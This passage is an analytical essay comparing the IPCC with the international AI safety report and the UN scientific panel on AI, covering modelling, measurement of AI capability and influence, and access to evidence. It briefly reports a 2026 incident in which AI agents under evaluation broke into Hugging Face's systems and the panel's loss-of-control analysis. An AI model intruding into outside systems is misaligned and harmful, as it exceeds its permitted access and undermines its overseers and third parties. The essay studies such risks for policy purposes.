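Some social scientists think merging the disciplines is a mistake. *Towards integration* (Schulte, Yowargana and colleagues, 2024) reports that critics such as Frank Geels and Clive Spash object because the disciplines have different ideas of what counts as knowledge, while Noel Castree thinks merging distracts from deeper questions.

A modeller could represent the yellow vest protests as a limit on how high a fuel tax can go, and the model would then recommend a lower tax. But many of the protesters supported action on climate change and objected to who was paying. Someone who had interviewed them might recommend keeping the tax and compensating rural drivers. The limit leaves out the reason for the protests, which was the useful part, and would be wrong as soon as the government changed the policy.

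Modellers reply that every model simplifies, and that leaving society out is a worse simplification than including it roughly. Trutnevyte and colleagues argue that governments need estimates of how much a policy would change, and that if models omit social change, the advice will lean towards technology and prices, which are easier to quantify. They add that IAMs already contain assumptions about behaviour, such as limits on how fast people adopt a new technology, so part of the choice is whether to test such assumptions. Modellers also complain that critics treat very different models as if they were the same.

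IAM research appears in every chapter of the reports since 2001, and Gusheva and colleagues suggest that it helps to connect them, which other fields haven't done. If its share kept falling and nothing replaced it, authors on transport, land and finance might have less in common to work from.

Which side is right depends on the subject. Equations work well for measurable patterns that hold in many places, such as falling costs, but poorly for protests, whose causes vary from place to place. Schulte and colleagues interviewed experts from several disciplines and found that in practice the choice of approach often depends on the project's aims and on what is feasible.

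### What other mixed fields can expect

Only some causes of the IPCC's ranking are specific to the IPCC. A panel whose text did not need government approval would be under less pressure to prefer findings that name no country. It would still have to combine results that are easy to compare with results that aren't, and its authors would still depend on research that funders had paid for years earlier. Adding sociologists to the author list would help less than expected if few sociologists had received funding to study the subject.

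A field that combines quantitative and qualitative disciplines should therefore expect some to rank above others, even if nobody wants this. The ranking will probably appear when one group has a model whose results the others need. In the study of structural AI risk, that group might be economists with a model like GATE. Their growth rates would fit easily into a summary, while a political scientist's account of how officials stop listening to citizens might get a good chapter but be left out of the summary. Modelers would first add the social findings that are easiest to count, so they would include lost wages long before lost influence.

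The IPCC's full reports came to draw on a wider mix of disciplines, but the summary changed much less. A panel that checked only its author list or its references could miss such a gap. It could instead compare each discipline's share of the chapters with its share of the summary while the text is still a draft.

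## The scientific panels that now assess AI

Governments and researchers have called for an "IPCC for AI" since at least 2018, when Canada and France proposed an international panel modelled on the IPCC. It became the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 28 countries and the European Union that researched a range of AI questions. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the calls more urgent. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, both former Google executives, argued in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. Two bodies now do part of that job. One grew out of a British summit and studies risks from the most advanced systems, and the other is a United Nations panel that covers nearly everything except military uses.

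### A report with one person in charge

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a report on what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads the work. The British government set the procedures alone and gave Bengio full editorial control (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*).

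He and his writers summarise published work and do no new research. They cover only general-purpose AI, the kind that can do many different tasks, so they exclude facial recognition and the algorithms that recommend videos. They also leave out its benefits. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations each had a representative on an advisory panel, whose members could comment on drafts and record their dissent. The Irish representative objected that the tone was "excessively negative". The advisers listed in the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), included Britain's chief scientific adviser and an official of the US Department of Commerce.

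That interim edition came out in May 2024, and the first two full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has writers from universities, think tanks such as Demos and the Carnegie Endowment, and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

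The first full edition divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic group, which comes closest to structural AI risk, covered jobs, market concentration, the gap between countries in AI research, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition has only two headings in that group, jobs and human autonomy. Autonomy here means a person's ability to make informed choices, which may weaken after long reliance on a chatbot. Neither heading covers the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, that of citizens' influence over governments and companies.

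Unlike a modeller, Bengio's writers can leave a disagreement unresolved. The Guardian's summary of the first full edition, *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, quotes their account of opinion on whether people might lose control of AI. Some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

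AI assessments go out of date quickly. In the same article, Bengio told the Guardian that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could not yet plan far enough ahead to eliminate jobs wholesale. A year later, at a meeting recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he was asked what had changed since the previous edition and named the rapid rise of agents that can work for long periods with little human oversight.

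### Forty members, one year

In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, the members of the United Nations promised to create a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Secretary-General invited nominations, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 experts for three years. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups. They serve as individuals, and each has promised to take no instructions from any government or other source. They elected two chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

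The members first met in March 2026. By 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, they had published a preliminary report, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). It came out just in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva. The next annual report will go to the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

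The panel can publish short briefs on single subjects between its annual reports. Its first, in September 2026, covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's announcement, explains that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allowed it to. The panel found all three conditions in this case. It did not predict that a severe loss of control would follow, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

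The second brief, published in November and summarised in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, covers what countries need to benefit from AI. It finds that a country can benefit without developing a leading model of its own.

### Concentrated power in seven domains

The preliminary report has an overview followed by findings in seven domains. The concentration of AI in a few companies and countries is a structural question relevant to all seven, so the report's treatment of it is a good test of whether the panel has integrated the disciplines or only collected their findings.

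| Domain | What the panel writes about concentration | What it expects to follow |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | Spending on computing has reached the scale of national industrial projects, most of it in the United States | Nothing stated |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Farming AI lasts best as shared public infrastructure | Unequal benefits where infrastructure is poor |
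| Economy | A few firms dominate chips, cloud computing and leading models | These firms can charge high prices to everyone else |
| Security and environment | Companies and countries compete | A race to the bottom on safety |
| Human rights and democracy | A few firms hold most computing power and data | A risk of authoritarianism |
| Culture, autonomy and children | Some groups develop, own and govern AI and others don't | AI serves most languages badly |
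| Management and governance | A few companies build the leading models | Problems of reliability and access |

The fact is almost the same in each row, but the conclusion drawn from it differs by domain. According to the overview, organisations in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91 per cent of these models. At some steps in the supply chain for AI chips, one firm has at least 80 per cent of the world market.

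The overview also comes closest to connecting economics with politics. In one paragraph, the panel warns that countries that rely on taxing labour may run into fiscal trouble if production shifts from labour to capital. In the next, it warns that companies may capture their regulators and that democracy may suffer. It does not link the two warnings, although a central argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that a state needs its citizens less when it no longer depends on their taxes. The tax problem comes up again in the economy domain, but only as a question for further study.

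The panel draws one causal chain, from AI technology through access, adoption and diffusion (the spread of AI among firms, sectors and countries) to economic outcomes such as productivity and jobs. The earlier table, which set AI beside carbon dioxide, listed five links from AI to political influence, and the panel's diagram covers roughly the first two. The members admit that researchers poorly understand how individuals' interactions with AI add up to effects on civic life.

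The economy domain contains numbers that could extend the chain. The panel cites Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenario, in which labour's share of income falls from about 60 per cent towards zero once AI can do more than about 80 per cent of tasks. If the share fell to 10 per cent, taxes on wages would supply 14 per cent of revenue, down from 69, at the earlier example's tax rates of 30 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on profits. A political scientist could start from that figure, but the democracy domain does not include it.

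The evidence is also much weaker on the political side. In the economy domain, the panel bases its claim about market power on OECD work. In the democracy domain, it supports its claim about the risk of authoritarianism with two arguments by critics of the technology industry: Yanis Varoufakis's book *Technofeudalism* and an article on "technofascism" by Mark Coeckelbergh, who is a member of the panel. The claim about authoritarianism may well be right, but the executive summary includes a version of it without indicating that the evidence is weaker than for the count of AI models.

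The panel brings technical and economic findings together in one place, where it cites a survey in which Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI researchers and skilled forecasters about American productivity. The economists' median forecast was that AI would add 1.2 per cent a year by 2030, and 1.9 to 2.0 per cent if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained after everyone had assumed the same rate of AI progress, so economists mostly disagree about how the economy will absorb AI. Shared scenarios make this kind of result possible because everyone answers for the same future.

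Elsewhere, the domains do not use shared scenarios. The AI science domain describes what may happen in the short, medium and long term, up to systems that improve themselves, but does not link these developments to particular years or levels of ability. The economy domain compares forecasts that range from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. Readers therefore can't tell which economic forecast corresponds to which AI development.

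Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, employment has fallen by about 15 per cent relative to others, while a Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the American figure covers only young workers, so part of the gap may come from differences in which workers were studied.

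Some of this is due to haste. The executive summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the economy domain gives roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only, compared with 1940. Forty people with about three months had little time to read one another's work. But the IPCC had years and still ended up with the cost of cutting emissions in one report and the damage from warming in another.

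### Who the members are

The panel lists its members by country but not by field, so the exact mix of disciplines is hard to establish. It sorts their expertise into four groups: core technology; applications; safety and infrastructure; and policy, ethics and impact. Social science, law and philosophy all fall into the last group. Coeckelbergh is a philosopher, and Sonia Livingstone, from Britain, studies children and digital media. Most of the other members work in computing or engineering.

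The panel's 40 members do not include the economists whose forecasts it compares, such as Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek. At the IPCC, by contrast, most of the modellers whose results fill Working Group III's summary helped write the report. Outsiders may judge the forecasts more impartially, but they are also less likely to notice when a forecast addresses a question in someone else's field.

At least nine of the panel's 40 members appear as authors in the report's list of nearly 400 references, Bengio and the German computer scientist Bernhard Schölkopf several times each. This is hard to avoid in a small field and doesn't prove bias. But governments will rely on the report for AI's effects on children, where it draws on Livingstone's work, and its section on persuasion draws on the work of another member, Rita Orji. The General Assembly's choice of members will therefore partly determine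 which research the report includes.

### Ownership or speed

Neither body works as the IPCC does.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate, the IPCC selects | The British government chose the chair, who leads a team of writers | The General Assembly appoints 40 members after an open call |
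| Whether governments approve the text | Yes, the summary line by line | No, but their representatives comment and may dissent | No |
| How the work is divided | Three working groups and a Synthesis Report | One team | One panel, seven domains |
| How often it reports | Every six to eight years | Every year, with updates | Every year, with briefs |

Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the IPCC's text, but consensus is slow, as the deadlock over the seventh cycle's timetable shows.

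Pouget and colleagues wrote their paper after a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's Martin School, while the UN was still negotiating. They thought no single institution could do everything people wanted from an "IPCC for AI". Including every country slows a process, and covering every subject makes it less coherent. But a report only on the dangers of advanced AI would put off countries that worry more about missing its benefits. Relying only on peer-reviewed research would exclude much of the newest work.

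So they proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, which governments would help write, on the model of the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a narrower one every year on the risks of advanced AI, hosted permanently by a body outside the UN. They considered the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council as hosts, and found a serious weakness in each. The safety institutes, for example, had the technical knowledge but represented a small group of mostly rich countries. Formal agreements and some shared advisers would connect the two reports without letting a dispute over one delay the other.

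The narrow yearly report exists, more or less, though Britain still provides its secretariat. For the broad report, the UN chose a panel of scientists who report every year without needing governments to approve the text. This is close to the design that Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They compared that design to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. They argued that the committee's approach works because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only 31 member countries and avoids the economics of nuclear power. Both AI reports are now produced quickly by scientists, and there is no slower report that governments approve.

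Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains part of the reason in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence and got their way on the text. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance. They couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that leaves open how the panel should set its own rules. In the IPCC and IPBES, a similar body for biodiversity, a meeting of all member governments decides such rules, including the conflict-of-interest policy.

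Rapid progress in AI is a reason for the panel to report quickly. The panel cites a study that found the length of software tasks that leading AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At the slower rate, agents would handle tasks about three times as long after one year and about 4,000 times as long after seven, the usual length of an IPCC cycle. The trend may not last that long, but even two years of it would leave a report badly out of date. The September brief came out within months of the incident it describes.

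Reporting quickly helps less with the questions that matter for structural risk. Researchers can measure an AI system's abilities within days of its release, but they need years of tax records and election results to see whether governments listen less to citizens. The panel describes the evidence on collective effects as snapshots. If it reports new evidence every year, it will tend to say more about the technology than about society.

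Freedom from government approval has also had mixed results. The panel reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 per cent. Delegates in an approval session might have cut those figures, as IPCC delegates have cut comparable ones. But the members were cautious even without delegates present. In a passage on AI in elections, they refer to a fake recording of "a sitting Head of State", and they name Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential election, only in a footnote. They also call a United Nations platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments and AI developers. Governments might have questioned this, since they had asked in their resolution for a panel that does not prescribe policy.

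Two other bodies offer a middle course. Governments also approve IPBES summaries, but usually in less detail than the IPCC's, and a cycle takes about three years. The General Assembly passes resolutions acknowledging the radiation committee's reports, which gives them some standing without negotiation over each sentence. It could do the same for the AI panel's reports every year.

### Independence from companies and from the UN

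According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The United Nations announced the report as the work of people independent of any government, company or institution. Members have promised not to take instructions, but employees know without being told what would embarrass their employers. In the panel's defence, people inside these companies know things about advanced AI that outsiders can't easily learn, and four members can't outvote 36. The preliminary report also criticises the industry, stating that developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems and that assurance depends largely on their goodwill.

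Governments were also wary of the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and control of AI policy. Oweke reports that governments wanted the UN to provide logistics but not advice, and did not want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. Nine officials from UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office, served as rapporteurs for the preliminary report. The panel says that the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings, and that the people who help edit its texts answer to panel members on content.

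The two AI bodies also share people and ideas. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. Amandeep Gill, who heads the UN panel's secretariat, sat on the advisory panel of the first safety report. The UN panel took one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma", from the safety report. The dilemma is that policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. Pouget and colleagues had recommended some overlap of this kind but warned the UN against relying on a single source for its view of advanced AI. Agreement between the two bodies' reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be.

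### A definition without developers

Two weeks after the preliminary report came out, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and compared it with earlier official definitions.

| Definition | Where people appear |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | People define the system's objectives and design its level of autonomy |
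| OECD, 2023 | Neither phrase remains |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The system is again "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| UN panel, 2026 | No designers and no objectives |

He argues that governments will copy the definition into policies, which will then overlook the companies that decide what a system is for. He also objects to the phrase "learn from experience" for a machine that processes data, because it makes the system sound like a person. He traces the wording to Bengio's concern about AI escaping human control, which he thinks draws attention to the machine and away from its makers.

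The panel's own text answers part of this criticism. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the members write that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment. They also point out that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and they describe AI's power to persuade as something engineers create. The explanation that points to Bengio is doubtful too, because the first full safety report, which he also led, treated AI's future as a matter of human choice. Computer Weekly quotes its statement that who benefits from AI, and what risks people face, depend on the choices of societies and governments. The OECD had removed "human-defined" from its definition of AI three years before the panel wrote its own.

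Salvaggio is still right about the wording, because people who draft laws copy definitions far more often than passages like the one on page 38. The omission matters particularly for structural risk, which arises from the pressures on the people who build and use AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Ressa warned at the launch that the forces driving AI forward will not deliver its benefits, which is close to the structural view. Those forces act on companies and governments, and the definition leaves out both.

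### Parts of the IPCC that are missing

Both AI bodies adopted the IPCC's basic method of reviewing published research rather than doing their own. The UN panel also borrowed the IPCC's rule that an assessment should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and its insistence on having members from every region. The UN panel rejected government approval of its reports and the IPCC's long assessment cycle.

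Other parts are missing, though no one has clearly argued against them. The preliminary report has no fixed vocabulary for confidence, so it uses "could" both for the risk of authoritarian rule and for much better-supported findings. It also had no outside review like the IPCC's, because the UN panel plans to consult experts widely after the preliminary report. Even a quick one would probably have caught the two dates for the jobs figure and the disclaimer in which members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where they must have meant "unanimous".

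Neither body has an equivalent of the warming calculation that links the IPCC's Working Group III scenarios to Working Group I's physics. The UN panel also has no Synthesis Report. The IPCC's working groups follow a sequence from physical change to harm to response, which shows where one group's results should feed into another's. The UN panel's seven domains are instead divided by subject, and several cover causes, harms and remedies at once.

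Resolution 79/325 limits the panel to non-military matters, so the panel can't assess whether AI weapons might push rival states towards war, which was one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first examples of structural risk. It also can't examine what happens when an army no longer needs many soldiers.

The thematic briefs could combine findings across domains without a change to the resolution. The brief on the Hugging Face incident already followed a single event from the training of the agents to the rules that govern them. The panel's list of possible subjects for further briefs includes the environment, child safety, governance instruments, space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets, but not wages, taxes or political power.

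## Where the comparison between climate and AI breaks down

The UN panel could adopt a fixed vocabulary for confidence at its next meeting, because nothing about AI prevents it. Other methods from climate assessment are harder to copy because they rely on features of the climate that may have no equivalent in AI, such as a gas that anyone can measure.

### The search for a common unit

In 2005 the European Union capped emissions from power stations and factories and let companies trade permits to emit. Emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47 per cent, and the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes permits for the most advanced AI as well. But permits need a common unit of measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, and scientists can express other gases as an equivalent amount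 of carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, or about 80 over twenty years. Somebody has to choose the period, but the same conversion then applies to everyone.

GATE's effective compute also combines chips and software into one number. Researchers can estimate the number of chips from sales. They can't observe software efficiency directly, so they infer it from how much less computing a newer algorithm needs to reach the same score on a test, and the estimate may change with the test. The larger problem is that effective compute doesn't depend on what the chips are used for, so it would be the same whether a government used them to check medical scans or to read its citizens' messages.

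METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes how METR did this with 228 tasks, mostly in software. Engineers made timed attempts at each task, usually about four, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. It then gave the tasks to AI models and, for each model, fitted a curve relating the human time to the model's chance of success. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. For example, a model that completes nine in ten of the ten-minute tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and one in ten of the hundred-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours.

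The best models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and this length, called the time horizon, doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between engineers would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few to show its limit.

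A horizon also depends on the test used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) treats such horizons as summaries of one set of tasks and one group of people, so they would change if either did.

For human influence, the choice of tasks matters more than the statistics. METR rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2, with no task above 8. The tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context. A judge hearing a plea, or a soldier deciding whether to obey an order, works under the opposite conditions. In November 2026 METR added tasks that need more judgment, and AI did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff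 found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The share of tasks that AI has automated is closer to what economists study, but it counts all work equally. Suppose a country has 10 million workers, of whom 200,000 are police officers, soldiers and prison guards. If AI takes over half the work in every other job, the automated share is 49 per cent. If it replaces only those 200,000, the share is 2 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why the second case may be more dangerous. These workers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the families they come from may lose their loyalty. Replacing them with AI could remove both restraints.

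Better tests could improve all three measures, but human influence is harder to measure because nobody has a reference point for it. Kulveit and colleagues ask how to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces them. When a minister's AI system drafts a law, the minister may have gained power or given it away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong influence, but offers it only as shorthand. Someone has to decide whose influence counts and in what forms, and a score of 0.5 could describe a country where everyone has some say or one where half the people have all of it. The same work points out that people can depend on AI without losing power to it, just as patients who depend on surgeons can still refuse an operation.

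*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises a deeper difficulty that more data would not resolve. An outsider can check whether a company still controls its AI because the company has a board and stated aims, but humanity has no central authority or agreed goals to check against. A carbon price requires an estimate of the damage from one more tonne of emissions, and a shared scenario requires one number that summarizes nearly everything the next group must know. No measure of AI yet does either job for influence.

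### Physics stays the same when policy changes

A carbon tax does not change how much heat a given amount of carbon dioxide traps, which is why physicists can use evidence from the ice ages to estimate warming in 2100. But the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past economic data can stop holding once a government acts on them, because people adjust to the new policy. The social half of a climate model has this weakness too, as the unexpectedly fast fall in the price of solar panels showed. Nearly every part of a model of AI's effect on society would have it. Even the steady growth in the length of tasks AI can complete depends on a continued supply of money, chips and new ideas.

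AI also changes the relations that a modeller would want to estimate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts, mainly about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They note that AI can give attackers new methods and shift the balance between attack and defence, so estimates made before the shift no longer apply. Data from a world without AI is also disappearing. Once most attackers use AI, researchers can't observe how often attacks would succeed without it, and may have to test volunteers instead. Climate researchers can't observe an Earth without the extra greenhouse gases either, but they can simulate one.

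Feedback adds a technical problem for Bayesian networks, one of the methods that Jackson and colleagues review. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. The arrows can't form a loop, but structural risk involves many feedback loops, such as companies that grow rich, influence the rules and grow richer. A modeller can get round this by giving each year its own copy of the diagram, so that wealth in 2027 affects rules in 2028, but the model grows quickly. Ten uncertain quantities form 45 pairs, each of which may be correlated. Over five years, they become 50 quantities and 1,225 pairs. Jackson and colleagues find that most current models assume the quantities are independent, which is rarely justified.

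History may also leave out the condition that matters. Suppose a researcher uses rentier states to estimate how influence falls when a government needs its citizens' taxes less:

influence = (wage-funded share / its starting value)^0.5 × (human share of the security forces)^m

In every rentier state on record, people have staffed the security forces, so the second bracket is 1 whatever the value of m. The data therefore fit equally well whether m is 0.1 or 1. If AI replaced four-fifths of the police and army in the earlier tax example, where the first term falls to 0.75, influence would be 0.64 if m is 0.1, a modest loss, and 0.15 if m is 1, a nearly total one. Evidence from oil states can't show which to expect.

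Climate economists already face some of this difficulty to a lesser degree. But the physical half of a climate model is stable, and a model of AI and political influence would have no equivalent. The IPCC can use small climate models to pass one group's findings to another because those findings will still hold in fifty years. A similar model for AI would need new estimates every time the AI systems changed, and its users would not always know when they had changed.

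### Forecasts that change the outcome

Warming and AI both depend partly on what people expect, unlike the path of a comet. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *Climate Endgame* that the idea of "nuclear winter", a global cooling after a nuclear war, strengthened public support for disarmament in 1983. They credit the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C with a similar wave of concern. Expectations can also encourage delay, as Anderson and Peters feared when scenarios relied on removing carbon later.

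A forecast and the reaction to it can reach stable values. Suppose, for example, that the world would warm by 4°C if nobody forecast anything, and that each degree of forecast warming prompts emissions cuts that prevent a quarter of a degree. A forecast of 4°C then leads to 3°C of warming, and a revised forecast of 3°C leads to 3.25°C. Further revisions converge on 3.2°C, the only forecast that is still correct after people react to it.

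With AI, forecasts may instead speed up what they predict. Suppose forecasters expect full automation in 20 years, and investors respond by spending enough to achieve it in 16. A new forecast of 16 years attracts more money and shortens the wait to 13.6 years, and with repeated updates the forecast settles at 10. Governments may also speed up development if they expect a rival to automate first. This effect is weaker in climate, though the economist Hans-Werner Sinn has argued that owners of oil fields may pump faster if they expect strict climate policy later.

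Forecasts are harder to check when people act on them. If someone predicts 4°C of warming and people cut emissions in response, the forecast looks wrong. Climate researchers largely avoid this problem by making projections conditional on emissions. They can test a projection from 1990 by putting in the emissions that actually followed and comparing projected with observed warming. AI forecasters could make their predictions conditional on spending or computing power in the same way, so climate and AI differ here only in degree.

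People may also ignore a forecast or despair at it. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has worked on climate change for most of their career, argues that climate campaigners relied too heavily on fear and produced denial and helplessness. Kemp and colleagues find that the evidence on frightening messages is mixed. If the public's response to climate warnings is still uncertain after years of study, AI modellers have little basis for putting a number on the response to AI warnings.

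### Evidence that companies hold

Exxon's scientists forecast warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s, but the company later cast doubt on the science in public. It could not keep the evidence to itself, because university researchers had thermometers, ice cores and the same physics. Governments report their own emissions, and some report badly, but anyone can check their combined reports against measurements of carbon dioxide in the air.

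Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere directly, but outside researchers studying AI depend on developers for much of their evidence. In November 2026 METR published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, a leading developer. Outside readers saw a heavily redacted version, according to Newsroom America. Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues complained that developers highlight successes over failures and have no standard form for reporting test results. Public databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped to exploit them. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) adds that regulators will find dangerous abilities harder to see as they spread beyond the largest companies.

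The situation is more mixed for structural risk, because some of the evidence is about society rather than AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things to track, and very different groups hold the data on them.

| What to track | Who has the data |
|---|---|
| Wages' share of income | Statistical offices, which publish it |
| How complex laws have become | Anyone who reads them |
| AI's share of GDP | Nobody yet, though AI companies know their own sales and usage |
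| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Each company |
| Money that AI systems spend without supervision | Companies and their banks |
| AI's part in policing and the army | Governments, which often keep it secret |

A researcher could therefore follow the wage share for decades and never learn who, or what, had been making the decisions.

Law could change this. California already requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. But it defines a catastrophe by more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, so the law would not cover a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and the economy grows. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods and that experts disagree about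 what they are. They recommend independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, with the most sensitive details going to fewer people.

Until something like that exists, the IPCC's method of reviewing published research works less well for AI. It suits climate science because most of the important evidence is published, but a panel on AI may be able to assess only the evidence that companies chose to release.

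### Agreement on the hazard

The scientific debate over whether the world was warming overlapped with the economic debate over the cost. Nordhaus built the DICE model around 1990, and in July 1995 governments fought over what monetary value to put on a life, four months before the IPCC cautiously reported a human influence on the climate. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, gives 2001 as the date of a very strong consensus that humans were responsible. By then governments had held an environmental conference in Stockholm in 1972, agreed on a climate treaty in 1992 and begun yearly summits in 1995.

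Economists agreed early on one link, from carbon dioxide to warming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The range was wide, but Nordhaus and his critics could both use it while they disagreed about the later links.

AI researchers have no such range for their first link. Perlo contrasts Yoshua Bengio, who thinks AI may threaten humanity's existence, with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who dismissed the idea as "complete B.S." *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading AI research conference run a consensus process like the IPCC's. Such a process might settle what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, but computer scientists have no special knowledge of when a government stops responding to its citizens.

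The disagreement between Bengio and LeCun matters less for gradual disempowerment than for other risks, because Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that AI seeks power. They do assume that AI can replace people in nearly all work, and economists disagree about how soon that could happen and what its effects would be. Still, *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that the people who wrote two prominent AI scenarios, who disagree about the long term, met and found they agreed on a good deal.

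Perlo concludes that governments should negotiate on AI now, before scientists agree, as they did on climate. The climate precedent only partly supports this, because early talks produced a treaty before the consensus, but by Perlo's own account the summits failed to limit emissions. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain did not sign even a weak declaration. Disagreement among scientists also makes it harder, though not impossible, to write an IPCC-style summary, in which one group's firm findings support the next group's less certain ones. That disagreement could narrow as evidence accumulates.

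### When AI helps to write the assessment

According to *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025), the IPCC's first assessment cited about 60 per cent of the climate studies in a large database, and its sixth cited about 15 per cent. IPCC authors may be choosing better papers, but they may also be missing important ones. A machine learning program can learn from a sample of papers that experts have marked as relevant or irrelevant, then rank the rest so that people read those most likely to be relevant first. Other programs group papers by topic and show where research is thin.

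Al Khourdajie wrote in 2025 that AI tools could not yet judge the quality of a study or weigh conflicting findings, which is the main part of an IPCC author's work. AI has improved greatly since then, though METR's November results suggest that judging arguments is still among its weaker skills. Al Khourdajie describes two roles for the IPCC: a "producer" that builds and checks its own tools, and an "assessor" that examines AI-written reviews that others publish.

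*Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) describes four situations the IPCC might face by 2030, as thought experiments rather than forecasts.

| Future | How people use and regard AI | Difficulty for the IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of the agents | AI agents search the literature and update drafts, and most people accept this | Authors become checkers, and approval by human delegates looks outdated |
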